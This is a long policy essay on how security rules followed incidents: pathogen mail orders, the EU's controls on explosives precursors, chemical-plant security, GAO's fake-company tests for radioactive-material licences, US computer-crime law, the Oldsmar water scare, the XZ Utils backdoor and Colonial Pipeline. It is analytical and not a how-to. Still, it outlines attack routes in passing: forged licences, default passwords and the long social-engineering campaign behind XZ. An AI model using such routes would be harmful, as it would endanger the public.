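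These controls followed events ranging from a mail order that hurt nobody to a bombing that killed 168 people. The size of an event is a poor predictor of the rule that followed.

### Plague bacteria by post

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who inspected wells and tanks for an Ohio laboratory, ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, the world's largest repository of microorganisms. The supplier shipped them. Harris had belonged to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, and his employer said he had used its certification without permission, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail*. Staff at the supplier became suspicious when he called to ask why the order was late, and police found the unopened vials in his car.

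Harris said he was researching a book, and nobody proved that he planned an attack. Owning plague bacteria was not in itself a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him over the false order. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and got 18 months' probation (The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*). His case was a near miss at most, and closer to a demonstration that a supplier would send a lethal organism to a stranger who used someone else's credentials. According to the CDC, the federal public health agency, nobody had to report such transfers to the government before the law changed.

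Congress acted within a year. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which President Clinton signed in April 1996, required the health department to regulate transfers of "select agents", a list of dangerous organisms and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* attributes the rules to the Harris case, while an older page from the National Select Agent Registry (2010) attributes them to the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. These accounts are compatible, because the bombing gave Congress a reason to pass a large anti-terrorism act and Harris gave it a reason to include pathogens. Senator Orrin Hatch's separate bill on biological agents became part of the act. Harris had also placed his order only weeks after the bombing and less than two months after a cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and without those attacks his fraud might have led only to his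 conviction.

From 15 April 1997, anyone who wanted to send or receive a listed agent had to register with the CDC, which could inspect the site, according to Penn Almanac's *New Federal Provisions to Regulate Hazardous Substances*. The rule covered transfers, the step that had failed. But a laboratory that already held an agent and never shipped it did not have to register, so the government still did not know who held which agents. Harris drew attention to that gap in 1998, when FBI agents in Nevada arrested him with what they believed was anthrax but turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain. Early in 2001, before the next event, Kellman (2001) proposed licensing the possession of pathogens.

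### Possession, insiders and the trouble with lists

That event was the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which made 22 people ill, five of whom died. Within weeks Congress made it a crime to hold a biological agent without a peaceful justification, and barred some groups, such as people with serious criminal records, from holding listed ones. An act of June 2002 then required laboratories to register the agents they possessed and put their staff through background checks. The government issued interim rules that December and final ones in 2005, as APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) recounts. (APHIS is the agriculture department's animal and plant health agency.)

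The possession rules do worse on the hindsight test than the transfer rule. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, registration would not have stopped Ivins, because he worked with anthrax legitimately. The agencies did not require laboratories to assess the suitability of staff who handle the most dangerous agents until 2012.

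So a case with no victims led to the better-aimed rule, probably because investigators knew almost at once how Harris had got his bacteria. In 2002 nobody knew who had sent the letters, so Congress closed a real gap without knowing whether the killer had used it.

Critics also object to controlling organisms by list, partly because they consider the list too broad. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* pointed out that the list's 60 or so agents included many that medical researchers had long studied in search of vaccines and treatments. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) counted publications on anthrax and Ebola to test whether the rules had reduced research. Research had not shrunk, and more scientists were publishing than before, helped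 by a surge of federal money, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding. The rules may not account for all of the increase in cost, since fields that receive money quickly often spend it less efficiently.

The opposite complaint is that a list is too narrow because it omits any organism nobody has thought to add. A list also depends on careful drafting. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed a charge against a Georgia man accused of possessing ricin, a listed poison, because amendments had left the criminal statute out of step with the regulations. In 2019 Congress passed a redraft that, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report that year, would make clear which agents the crime covered. Still, laboratories can see from a list what they must register, whereas a rule covering anything dangerous would leave each scientist to guess.

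### How Europe controls bomb ingredients

In February 2004, staff at a self-storage company in west London told the police that a customer was storing 600 kilograms of fertiliser. Officers, who were already watching the customer's group, secretly replaced the fertiliser with a harmless substance. They arrested the men at the end of March, and a jury convicted five of them in 2007. Surveillance and the staff's report stopped the plot, and both worked because the plotters needed a bulky material.

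Later plotters favoured explosives made with hydrogen peroxide, which is also a bleach and disinfectant. They included the London bombers of July 2005, the men whose devices failed there two weeks later, the airliner plotters of 2006, and a group in Germany arrested in 2007 after police had secretly diluted its peroxide.

The EU's response was slow and did not follow any one plot. A 2008 action plan made it a priority to control the sale of explosives precursors, the chemicals used to make home-made bombs. Officials, chemical companies and retailers then worked on the details, and the Commission proposed a law in 2010. The resulting regulation passed in 2013 and took effect in September 2014. It restricted the most worrying chemicals and set a concentration limit for each. Lawmakers were meant to weigh the threat from a chemical, the volume of trade in it, and whether a weaker version would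 still do its ordinary job. For example, dilute peroxide is enough to clean a wound, so a limit on concentrated peroxide does not affect most households.

The regulation banned sales to the public above the limit, but governments could choose a milder control. Anyone could buy the chemicals on a second list, subject only to reporting.

| Control | What a private buyer had to do | What the authorities learned |
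|---|---|---|
| Ban | Use a weaker or different product | Illegal sales, if inspectors found them |
| Licence | Apply, state a purpose and usually pay €12–45 | Who held the chemical, and why |
| Registration (three chemicals only) | Give a name, which the shop recorded | Who had bought it, if anyone checked the records |
| Suspicious-purchase report | Nothing, unless the seller was worried | Purchases that struck a seller as odd |

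As of February 2018, twelve EU states banned every restricted chemical, eight required licences for all of them, and eight used a mix of regimes. The share of licence applications granted ranged from 1% to 86% across states. Some governments refused unless the applicant gave a good reason, while others approved unless they had a reason to refuse.

### What the evaluations found

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) contains the fullest evaluation of these rules. It found that 12 national authorities, about 70% of those that reported, thought restricted chemicals had become harder to buy. Some shops had stopped selling them even where the law allowed it, and suppliers reported no serious losses, because customers had switched to other products. Reports of suspicious purchases had increased. In 2015 a report from a shop helped German police stop a planned attack on a cycling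 race in Frankfurt.

Registration worked poorly. Investigators repeatedly discovered after an attack that the attackers had bought their chemicals under their real names. A person who expects to die in the attack has little reason to hide their identity, and most governments that used registration did not routinely check the records. Reporting depended on shop staff, many of whom did not know they sold anything of concern.

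Meanwhile, four attacks in Europe that involved home-made explosives left at least 195 people dead between November 2015 and May 2017, though gunmen killed most of the victims in Paris, the deadliest of the four. The attacks showed that determined people could still get the materials. They don't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how many attacks the controls prevented and some governments had only just begun to apply them. The Commission believed that some attackers had changed their methods partly to avoid the restrictions, which is displacement within a single type of weapon.

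The Commission's findings rest largely on the opinions of officials who enforce the rules and companies that follow them. The evaluators asked 273 businesses to answer a survey, and 24 replied. The Commission said it could not separate the regulation's effect from that of other counter-terrorism work, and it kept most details of incidents secret.

The findings led to a new regulation, which took effect in February 2021 and dropped registration as an option. It requires sellers to check buyers' identities and any business purpose they claim, extends reporting duties to online marketplaces, and adds two chemicals to the restricted list. Governments must run a criminal background check before they grant a licence, according to EUbusiness. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) gives the regulation's purpose as limiting public access and making sure that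 sellers report suspicious sales. The 2013 rules had the same aims, and the revision fixed how they were pursued.

The regulation has no end date, but EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* dates its scheduled evaluation to February 2026. In 2025 the Commission was consulting on issues including the threat from alternative chemicals (European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*), and it planned to propose a further revision in 2026 (European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025)). The American shoe rule had no comparable schedule.

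### The United States after the subway plot

American officials faced much the same threat and did not restrict sales. In September 2009 the FBI followed Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver from Colorado, to New York, where he and two friends planned to bomb the subway. He had bought his ingredients from beauty-supply shops. Investigators identified him through intelligence on his messages to al-Qaeda, and he pleaded guilty the next year. Police and the FBI asked retailers to watch for unusual purchases, but no federal law required shops to refuse or report them.

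The National Academies' 2018 report *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* compared a ban, a licensing system and a register of sales, and found that federal controls on ordinary retail sales were patchy. It did not choose among the options, but recommended that the Department of Homeland Security analyse them more rigorously and that government and business meanwhile expand voluntary measures such as training shop staff. Nine years after the plot, the United States was still at the stage the EU had reached around 2010.

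Part of the explanation is legal. No agency has the power over shops that the TSA has over airports, so licensing a beauty shop's customers would have needed a new law. The plot's ending also mattered because agents caught Zazi before he could act, and an arrest looks like proof that the existing system works.

That second reason cannot explain what happened with ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in the Oklahoma City bomb. The bombing killed 168 people in 1995, but Congress did not order controls on sales until December 2007. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked for comments in 2008 and published a proposed rule, *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, in 2011. The proposal would have required every buyer and seller to apply for a registration number, and officials would have screened applicants against the terrorist watchlist. In June 2019 the department released a technical study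 by Sandia National Laboratories (CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*), but it has never issued a final rule. Its budget summary for 2026, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment FY 2026 CISA Budget* (2026), still referred to a "delay".

The law's design made the delay more likely. It left the department to decide how much ammonium nitrate a product must contain before the rule applied, a technical question that took years to study. It also covered ordinary farmers, who use the fertiliser in bulk and have effective lobbyists. The EU's 2008 restriction on the same chemical was simpler. It barred the general public from buying the concentrated form and exempted farmers and professional users. An attacker can get around this by posing as a farmer, as Anders Breivik did in Norway before he bombed central Oslo in 2011. Still, the EU restriction has been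 in force for years, while the more thorough American one has not taken effect.

### A programme for chemical plants

By contrast, no terrorist had attacked a chemical plant in the United States when the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. HSToday describes the programme as a direct response to the September 2001 attacks. On that account, officials made the rule by analogy, having seen attackers turn airliners into weapons and asked what else they might use.

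Plants that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to report it. Officials picked out those where a theft or release would do the most harm, about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical sites. Each of these wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards, on matters such as fences, access and computer security, and inspectors visited to check. A plant could choose how to meet each standard, such as which type of fence or lock to use.

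The programme had defects. It relied on plants to report themselves, and the fertiliser depot in West, Texas, that exploded in April 2013 and killed 15 people had not reported its ammonium nitrate. That year GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the security plans it had already received. The reviews later sped up, and by the time the programme ended, most of the companies it regulated supported it.

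Congress had authorised the programme only for limited periods. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023), and the programme expired on 28 July. 3E, a trade publication, reported that trade associations and lawmakers from both parties were still trying to revive it.

GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that ran the programme, can no longer require plants to report chemicals, accept inspections or fix weaknesses. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and it has cut most of the site visits it offered as a voluntary replacement. Officials and companies both named the loss of staff vetting as the biggest problem. The programme had checked about 500,000 people against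 the terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but the department declined, arguing that it would be hard to run without the law behind it.

The checks found 13 people on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. Those 13 matches were not 13 plots, and the watchlist contains mistakes. But the checks cost the government only about $500,000 a year, which is $1 for each person. Suppose that an attack by an insider would cost $5 billion and that the checks would stop just one such attack in a hundred:

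p* = $500,000 / ($5 billion × 0.01) = 0.01 a year

With those illustrative inputs, the checks are worth what they cost the government if an insider attack would otherwise succeed once a century. Including the companies' own paperwork would raise the cost, but probably not enough to change that conclusion.

The case for the whole programme is harder to assess. CISA has not studied the effect of losing it and no longer keeps the inspection records in a form GAO could use. GAO relied on interviews with officials who had run the programme, three associations and six companies, all of whom had reasons to value it. The absence of attacks since July 2023 is also weak evidence about its value, because there were none before 2007.

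### Institute, West Virginia

An older American chemical law, which came about partly because of a leak that killed nobody, has lasted much better. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The company made the same gas at Institute, West Virginia, and assured residents that its plant was safe. On 11 August 1985, the Institute plant released a cloud of other toxic chemicals, and about 135 people went to hospital.

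Fourteen months later Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It requires companies to tell local officials what hazardous chemicals they hold and to report dangerous releases immediately. Communities must plan for an accident, and many manufacturers must publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release every year. The law is still in force and has no expiry date.

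Bhopal probably did more than Institute to bring this about, and states such as New Jersey already had right-to-know laws that Congress could copy. Institute then proved that being far from Bhopal did not keep Americans safe. The Manila airliner plot of 1995 had no such counterpart in the United States. Because Institute was an accident, it cannot show how lawmakers respond to attackers, but it suggests that a small event at home can make them take a disaster abroad more seriously.

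The act is also well aimed. Doctors in Bhopal had treated patients without knowing what the patients had inhaled, and officials in West Virginia complained that the company had been slow to alert them. Disclosure addresses both failures, whatever the chemical or the cause of the leak. The chemical releases that companies reported fell by nearly half in the act's first decade or so, but the companies measured these themselves, and changes in how they counted may explain some of the drop.

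### Fake companies and real licences

Weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials came to light without anyone being harmed or threatened. Hospitals and industry use these materials, but a terrorist could put them in a "dirty bomb". In 2003 GAO warned that flaws in the licensing system could help terrorists obtain them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which shares licensing with the states, issued new guidance to its examiners. A Senate subcommittee then asked GAO to test whether the guidance had solved the problem.

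GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) reported that investigators obtained a genuine NRC licence for a company that existed only on paper, almost without leaving their Washington office. They then altered the licence and used it to arrange purchases that would have added up to a dangerous quantity of radioactive material. GAO never took delivery, and told suppliers and regulators afterwards.

The NRC tightened its checks on new applicants and, with the states, built systems to track the more dangerous sources. In 2015 GAO tried again with three fictitious companies, and it published the results in 2016. Two applications failed and one succeeded, as White (2016), an NRC health physicist, stressed in the agency's reply. ExchangeMonitor's *GAO Uncovers Lax NRC Security Measures Radioactive Source Licenses* reported that, in the successful case, an official had accepted the company's promises to hire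 staff and build secure storage later. Three attempts are too few to give a failure rate, but they showed that the fault was one official's failure to apply an existing safeguard.

For the third test, from 2020, GAO set up five shell companies (NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*). Suppliers accepted forged licences and delivered radioactive material to one of the companies (GAO). This time the failure was in how sellers verified licences, and GAO recommended strengthening that verification.

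### Whether a demonstration is a better guide than a plot

GAO's tests identified the failed step more exactly than most plots do, because its investigators recorded what they submitted, who approved it and what happened next. They could also vary the attempt or repeat it after a reform. Zazi's plot was much less informative. His purchases went through without trouble, but no reporting duty existed then, so officials could not tell from his case whether one would have caught him.

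Plots, however, provide evidence of attackers' intent that tests cannot. Testers choose which step to test, so they may miss the route an attacker would prefer. GAO's success does not show that any terrorist has tried to get a radioactive licence, and a government that fixed every fault a clever tester could find would soon spend more than the risk justifies. The European plots showed that real attackers wanted peroxide and could buy it.

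The two kinds of evidence work best together, with plots indicating which materials attackers seek and tests showing whether a control on them holds. European law has some of this, since evaluators compared the purchase rules with what police had learned from attacks. American policy on radioactive materials has had the tests without the plots, and so without much public pressure. (GAO used the same method on AI chatbots in 2026.)

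Demonstrations create less urgency than real cases. The Harris case and GAO's tests exposed very similar weaknesses, in which a supplier or official trusted a document without checking the person behind it. The Harris case involved a real extremist and a real disease, soon after two massacres, and Congress legislated in 11 months. GAO first warned about licences for radioactive material in 2003, and 19 years later its investigators could still get the material delivered.

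## Rules that followed computer intrusions

Like GAO's investigators, some of the first famous computer intruders succeeded because nobody checked who they were. In the summer of 1983 the FBI tracked down the 414s, a group of young people in Milwaukee who had named themselves after the city's area code. They had entered dozens of computers by telephone, including machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They did little damage, though they erased some billing records at Sloan-Kettering.

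### WarGames and the 414s

Senator Abraham Ribicoff had already introduced a computer-crime bill in 1977, but it died in the Judiciary Committee, according to Taber, a computer specialist at IBM. The *Federal Computer Legislation Status Report* blamed six years of delay on disputes over wording, the administration's dislike of new bureaucracy and a lack of hard data. It also noted that press reports of hacking were increasing Congress's interest.

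The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, opened in June 1983. After President Reagan saw it, he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a thing could happen. A week later the general told him it could, according to The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?*, which draws on a history by Fred Kaplan. Six bills began moving through Congress later that year. In a White House memo that October, Roberts (1983) noted that the FBI still had no accurate figures on computer crime.

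Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, testified to a House subcommittee in September. The group had broken into Los Alamos using the manufacturer's default password, which was printed in the manual and had never been changed. Patrick said that common sense would prevent most intrusions and that nobody needed "million-dollar security measures". A Rand Corporation expert suggested disconnecting anyone who entered several wrong passwords. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) concluded that the greatest threat came from authorized users, not outsiders. It relied partly on 1,100 cases, most of which had come to light by accident, so nobody knew how typical they were.

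The evidence therefore pointed to careless passwords and dishonest staff, but Congress began with a criminal law on intrusion. Federal law did have a gap. An FBI official told the subcommittee that entering someone else's computer was not necessarily a federal crime if the intruder took and damaged nothing. In 1984 two of the 414s pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls, the closest offence prosecutors could find.

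The first federal computer-crime statute, passed in October 1984, made it a felony to obtain classified information from a computer without permission and a misdemeanour to pry into financial records or trespass in a government computer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added computer fraud, damage to data and trafficking in passwords. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) shows that the 414s directly influenced the text. They had gained access to the radiation records of 6,000 Sloan-Kettering patients and could have altered the doses. The Act generally made damaging data a felony only if it cost victims $1,000 or more in a year, but the committee dropped that threshold for tampering that might affect medical care.

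The committee also agreed with a survey by the American Bar Association that the best way to prevent computer crime was for businesses to protect themselves better, but Congress didn't require them to. In June 1987 the House debated a bill for a computer standards programme at the National Bureau of Standards, according to govinfo's *Computer Security Act*. The bill became law in January 1988, but it covered only federal systems.

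The 1986 act does fairly well on the variants test because it did not depend on the intruder's method. But the Senate committee rejected a sweeping statute and limited the act to computers of the federal government and certain financial institutions, and to crimes that crossed state lines. It also left trespass by government employees within their own departments mainly to workplace discipline, although the House subcommittee had named insiders as the greatest threat. The act does worse on hindsight, because one more statute would probably not have stopped Patrick. When a congressman asked him when he had first questioned the ethics of what he was doing, he answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." Criminal law also works only on people the police can identify and reach, and the act did not fix the weak passwords that Patrick had described. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris,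 released a program that spread through thousands of computers, partly by guessing such passwords. A jury convicted him in 1990, the first such verdict under the act.

### What "exceeds authorized access" meant

The 1984 statute also covered people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a purpose outside that permission. In 1986 the Senate committee replaced the wording of that provision with "exceeds authorized access", and said it was simplifying the language.

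Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* recounts that federal appeals courts disagreed about the phrase for more than a decade. Some courts thought it covered an employee who was entitled to see a file but opened it for a forbidden reason. On that reading, someone who broke an office rule against personal use of a work computer might have committed a federal crime. The act also allowed private lawsuits, so companies had a reason to argue for the broad reading. In 2013 the programmer Aaron Swartz killed himself while facing charges under the act. Senator Ron Wyden, who had taken part in the 1983 hearings as a young congressman, then proposed narrowing the act, but his bill never came to a vote.

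The Supreme Court settled the question in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a licence-plate database, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled by six to three that he had not broken the act, because that would have required him to enter an area of the computer that was off limits to him, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains. The majority noted that Congress had removed the reference to purpose in 1986. It also warned that the government's reading would criminalise a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", according to the Federalist Society. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had written the 1983 White House memo, dissented.

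The law was therefore aimed at the intruder, and for 35 years it was unclear who counted as one. That uncertainty also affected people who look for weaknesses in order to report them. The Justice Department did not adopt a policy against charging good-faith security researchers until May 2022. Without that assurance, such a law could discourage people from finding the unsecured systems that intruders use.

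### Oldsmar

*Florida Hack Exposes Danger to Water Systems* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2021) describes an incident on 5 February 2021 at the water plant in Oldsmar, a Florida city of about 15,000 people. An operator saw the cursor moving on his screen, and the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, which controls acidity, rose to 100 times its normal level. The operator quickly lowered it.

Three days later, County Sheriff Bob Gualtieri announced an unlawful intrusion. He said someone had clearly been trying to harm others, but he and city officials added that the public had never been at risk. The water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and alarms would have sounded first (Connecticut Public (2021)). Snopes' *Was a Florida Water Treatment Plant Hacked?* (2021) cautioned the next day that nobody had yet corroborated the officials' account. Federal agencies still issued a joint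 warning to water plants, and experts called the incident possibly the most successful cyberattack yet on American critical infrastructure, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023).

In March 2023 Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, told a conference that the incident had been a "non-event". Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reported his view that an employee had clicked the wrong buttons. He said the FBI had reached the same conclusion after a four-month investigation. If so, investigators knew this by the summer of 2021, nearly two years before the public heard it.

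The evidence for an attack includes the operator's report of a cursor he was not controlling and Gualtieri's statement that someone had entered the system twice that day. An outsider could have got in easily, because the plant's computers had remote-access software and staff shared one password for it. But nobody has published a technical trace of an outside connection, and police never named a suspect. Schneier (2021), in *Attack against Florida Water Treatment Facility*, accepted that someone had attacked the plant but guessed that the attacker was a disgruntled insider.

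The evidence that an employee made a mistake comes mostly from Braithwaite. He had inside knowledge of the investigation, but he had also been responsible for the plant and might have preferred a mistake to a security failure as the explanation. WTSP quoted him as saying that by the end of the inquiry the employee "was assumed to have caused it". The FBI said publicly only that it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident. The ABC Action News headline, *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened*, is therefore stronger than the FBI's statement. Employee error is the likelier explanation, but no independent investigator has published findings that would settle the question.

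### The water memorandum

On 3 March 2023, shortly before Braithwaite's account reached the press, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems during their regular inspections. It did not seek public comment first because its memorandum reinterpreted existing rules. It is hard to say how much Oldsmar contributed. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the EPA's stated reason was that many systems had not adopted basic precautions. But Oldsmar was the example people remembered, and in October 2023 Tech Newsday's *EPA rescinds cybersecurity rule for water systems* (2023) still described a hacker's attempt to poison the city.

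Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri challenged the memorandum in April, and two associations of water suppliers joined them. A federal appeals court suspended it on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, as ASDWA's *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys* (2023) reported. ASDWA represents the state officials who would have carried out the checks. The water suppliers' associations argued that the EPA had bypassed the process Congress had set for water security and had not consulted the public properly (AWWA, 2023). Iowa objected to the cost to small towns, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023). Neither objection depended on whether anyone had attacked Oldsmar.

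The memorandum would have been reasonably well aimed whether the incident was an attack or a mistake. An inspector could have noticed the shared password, which an attacker might have used, and might also have asked why the control software accepted a hundredfold increase in lye. A limit on that setting would protect against mistakes as well as attacks. In November 2023, about six weeks after the EPA withdrew the memorandum, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device was connected to the internet, and federal agencies said the hackers probably got in with a manufacturer's default password, as the 414s had done at Los Alamos 40 years earlier.

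The doubtful attack at Oldsmar may have helped to produce a useful measure, which then failed because of its legal form. But the false alarm also made each later warning about water systems easier to dismiss, and the officials who had publicised Oldsmar would have to issue those warnings.

### XZ Utils

The facts about the hidden backdoor in XZ Utils, a free data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system, were clear almost at once. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to the backdoor and announced it on 29 March. Anyone could inspect the code and confirm his finding.

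The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines. Aeva Black, one of the experts in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), said it could have become a "skeleton key" to many systems, particularly cloud services. The attacker had prepared for years, contributing useful code under the name Jia Tan while other fake accounts pressed the program's overworked volunteer maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, and fake accounts then urged the main Linux distributions to adopt the new version, according to the Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software*. Nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

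Little official action followed. The European Parliament had approved the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for makers of digital products, more than two weeks before Freund's discovery, so the act was not a response to it. Manojlovic (2024) circulated a statement from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on open-source software, in *xz incident shows the need for structural change*. The fund, which also existed before the discovery, said the incident showed how much remained to be done. NGI Commons' *Responding to XZ utils* records calls for governments to identify and support important components.

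Most of the response fell to the maintainers themselves. In a mid-2024 Tidelift survey of more than 400 maintainers, two-thirds said the incident had made them less trusting of contributors (*In the wake of the xz utils hack*). They were also spending about three times as much time on security as in earlier years, and most were still unpaid, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Tidelift had an interest in this finding because its business was paying maintainers on behalf of corporate customers. The increase in security work may also have begun before the backdoor.

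There are several plausible reasons why so little followed. No one had suffered a loss, and police had no suspect to put on trial. An obvious rule would also have burdened the wrong people, because imposing duties on volunteers might persuade them to stop. The well-aimed measure was funding, so that an important program would not depend on one tired person. That requires a budget rather than an order, and somebody has to decide which of many thousands of small programs matter.

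People could also read the escape as a success, since openness had allowed Freund to look. In *The xz Backdoor Should Not Happen Again*, Bozho drew the more worrying lesson that the next backdoor might not slow anything down. The comforting reading was partly true, but psychological experiments on near misses suggest that it leads people to take fewer precautions.

### Colonial Pipeline

The 2021 intrusion at Colonial Pipeline, by contrast, caused real disruption. On 7 May the company, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast, found that criminals had encrypted some of its business computers and wanted a ransom. It shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east. The criminals had reached only the business network, not the pipeline's controls, as many people assumed. Colonial itself stopped the fuel because it could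 not be sure how far they had got. Its chief executive told the Senate in June that they had entered through an old remote-access account that required only a password.

TSA is also responsible for pipeline security, and until then it had offered operators only voluntary guidelines. It issued its first compulsory directive on 27 May, 20 days after the attack, according to the Federal Register. The directive required operators to report incidents, name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, and compare their practices with TSA's existing advice. *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* still included all three duties years later. None of them would have stopped the intrusion, but they cost little and would help the government learn more about the next one.

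A second directive, in July 2021, prescribed technical measures in detail. Pipeline companies objected that TSA had consulted them too briefly and had written rules better suited to offices. An office can restart a computer to install an update, but restarting equipment that controls a pipeline may interrupt the flow or create a hazard. Although the companies had an obvious interest in lighter rules, their technical objection was sound.

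TSA largely accepted it. The version it issued in July 2022 set outcomes and let each company propose how to reach them (TSA (2022)). Operators had to separate their business and control networks so that one could keep running safely if intruders reached the other. They also had to restrict access, monitor their systems continuously and fix known flaws. These requirements do well on the hindsight test. Proper access controls would probably have kept the criminals out, and separated networks might have let Colonial keep pumping. The requirements also cover many other kinds of intrusion. It is harder to tell whether they work in practice, because operators must test their measures but the public does not see the results.

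TSA could correct its mistake within a year partly because each directive expires after about 12 months unless the agency renews it. At each renewal, staff can use what they have learned since the emergency. By contrast, Congress set no expiry date for the phrase "exceeds authorized access" and left the courts to work out what it meant.

The weakness of the arrangement is that TSA has relied on emergency directives for more than five years. In 2022 it promised to propose a permanent rule within a year, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *TSA revises pipeline cybersecurity directives at one-year mark, plans formal rulemaking*, but it did not publish the proposal until November 2024. Meanwhile it kept renewing the directives, and a new version of the technical one took effect on 3 May 2025, under a new administration (Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025)). At the start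 of 2026 TSA was asking for approval to collect operators' security plans for another three years. It expected 100 operators to spend 80,231 hours a year on the paperwork, according to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA*. That is about 800 hours each, less than half of one employee's working year, though the security measures themselves cost far more.

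## Why these rules are hard to remove

TSA's pipeline directives have outlasted the emergency that prompted them, as other security rules have. Travellers often assume that security rules never end. Eight rules from the airport, chemical, pathogen and computer cases, and one order about AI, allow a rough check of that assumption.

### How long nine rules lasted

| Rule | Start | End | Legal form | Who bore the cost | What ended it |
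|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on two AI models | About 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 (18 days) | Export-licence requirement | Anthropic and its customers | Commerce Department, after Anthropic accepted conditions |
| Water-system memorandum | March 2023 | October 2023 (7 months) | Agency memorandum | Water suppliers and states | EPA, after a court suspended it |
| Lighter ban | April 2005 | August 2007 (28 months) | Statute | Passengers and lighter makers | TSA, with permission from Congress |
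| Bag questions | 1986 | August 2002 (16 years) | Agency order to airlines | Passengers and check-in staff | TSA |
| Chemical-plant security | 2007 | July 2023 (16 years) | Statute with an expiry date | Chemical companies | Congress did not renew it |
| Shoe removal | August 2006 | July 2025 (19 years) | Agency procedure | Passengers | Homeland Security secretary |
| Liquid limit | 2006 | In force (20 years) | Agency order | Passengers | – |
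| Select-agent rules | April 1997 | In force (29 years) | Statute and regulations | Laboratories | – |
| Computer-crime law | October 1984 | In force (42 years) | Statute | Defendants and some security researchers | Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 |

The median rule has lasted 16 years, so the claim that such rules last is broadly right. But three of the nine ended within two and a half years, and the table leaves out measures so brief that few people remember them, such as the order for passengers to stay seated that followed the 2009 Detroit attempt. A list of well-known rules will therefore make rules look more durable than they are.

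How long a rule lasts is also a poor guide to how good it is. The select-agent rules control a step that attackers need, and shoe removal did badly on most of the five tests, yet both lasted about two decades or more.

### Blame for removing a rule

Justin Crabbe, a pilot who runs a private-jet booking company, told Skeptic that agencies expect blame if an attack follows the end of a rule, but that they are "not punished for retaining inconvenient rules". An official who thinks only of their own standing will keep a rule while

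q × B > S

Here q is the chance of an attack after removal, B is the blame the official would then suffer, and S is the credit for the time and money saved. Only attacks during the official's time in the job matter much. In August 2002, while reviewing the bag questions, the TSA began letting passengers take drinks through checkpoints, News On 6 reported. When the London plotters planned to use drinks bottles four years later, James Loy, who ran the agency in 2002, had already left.

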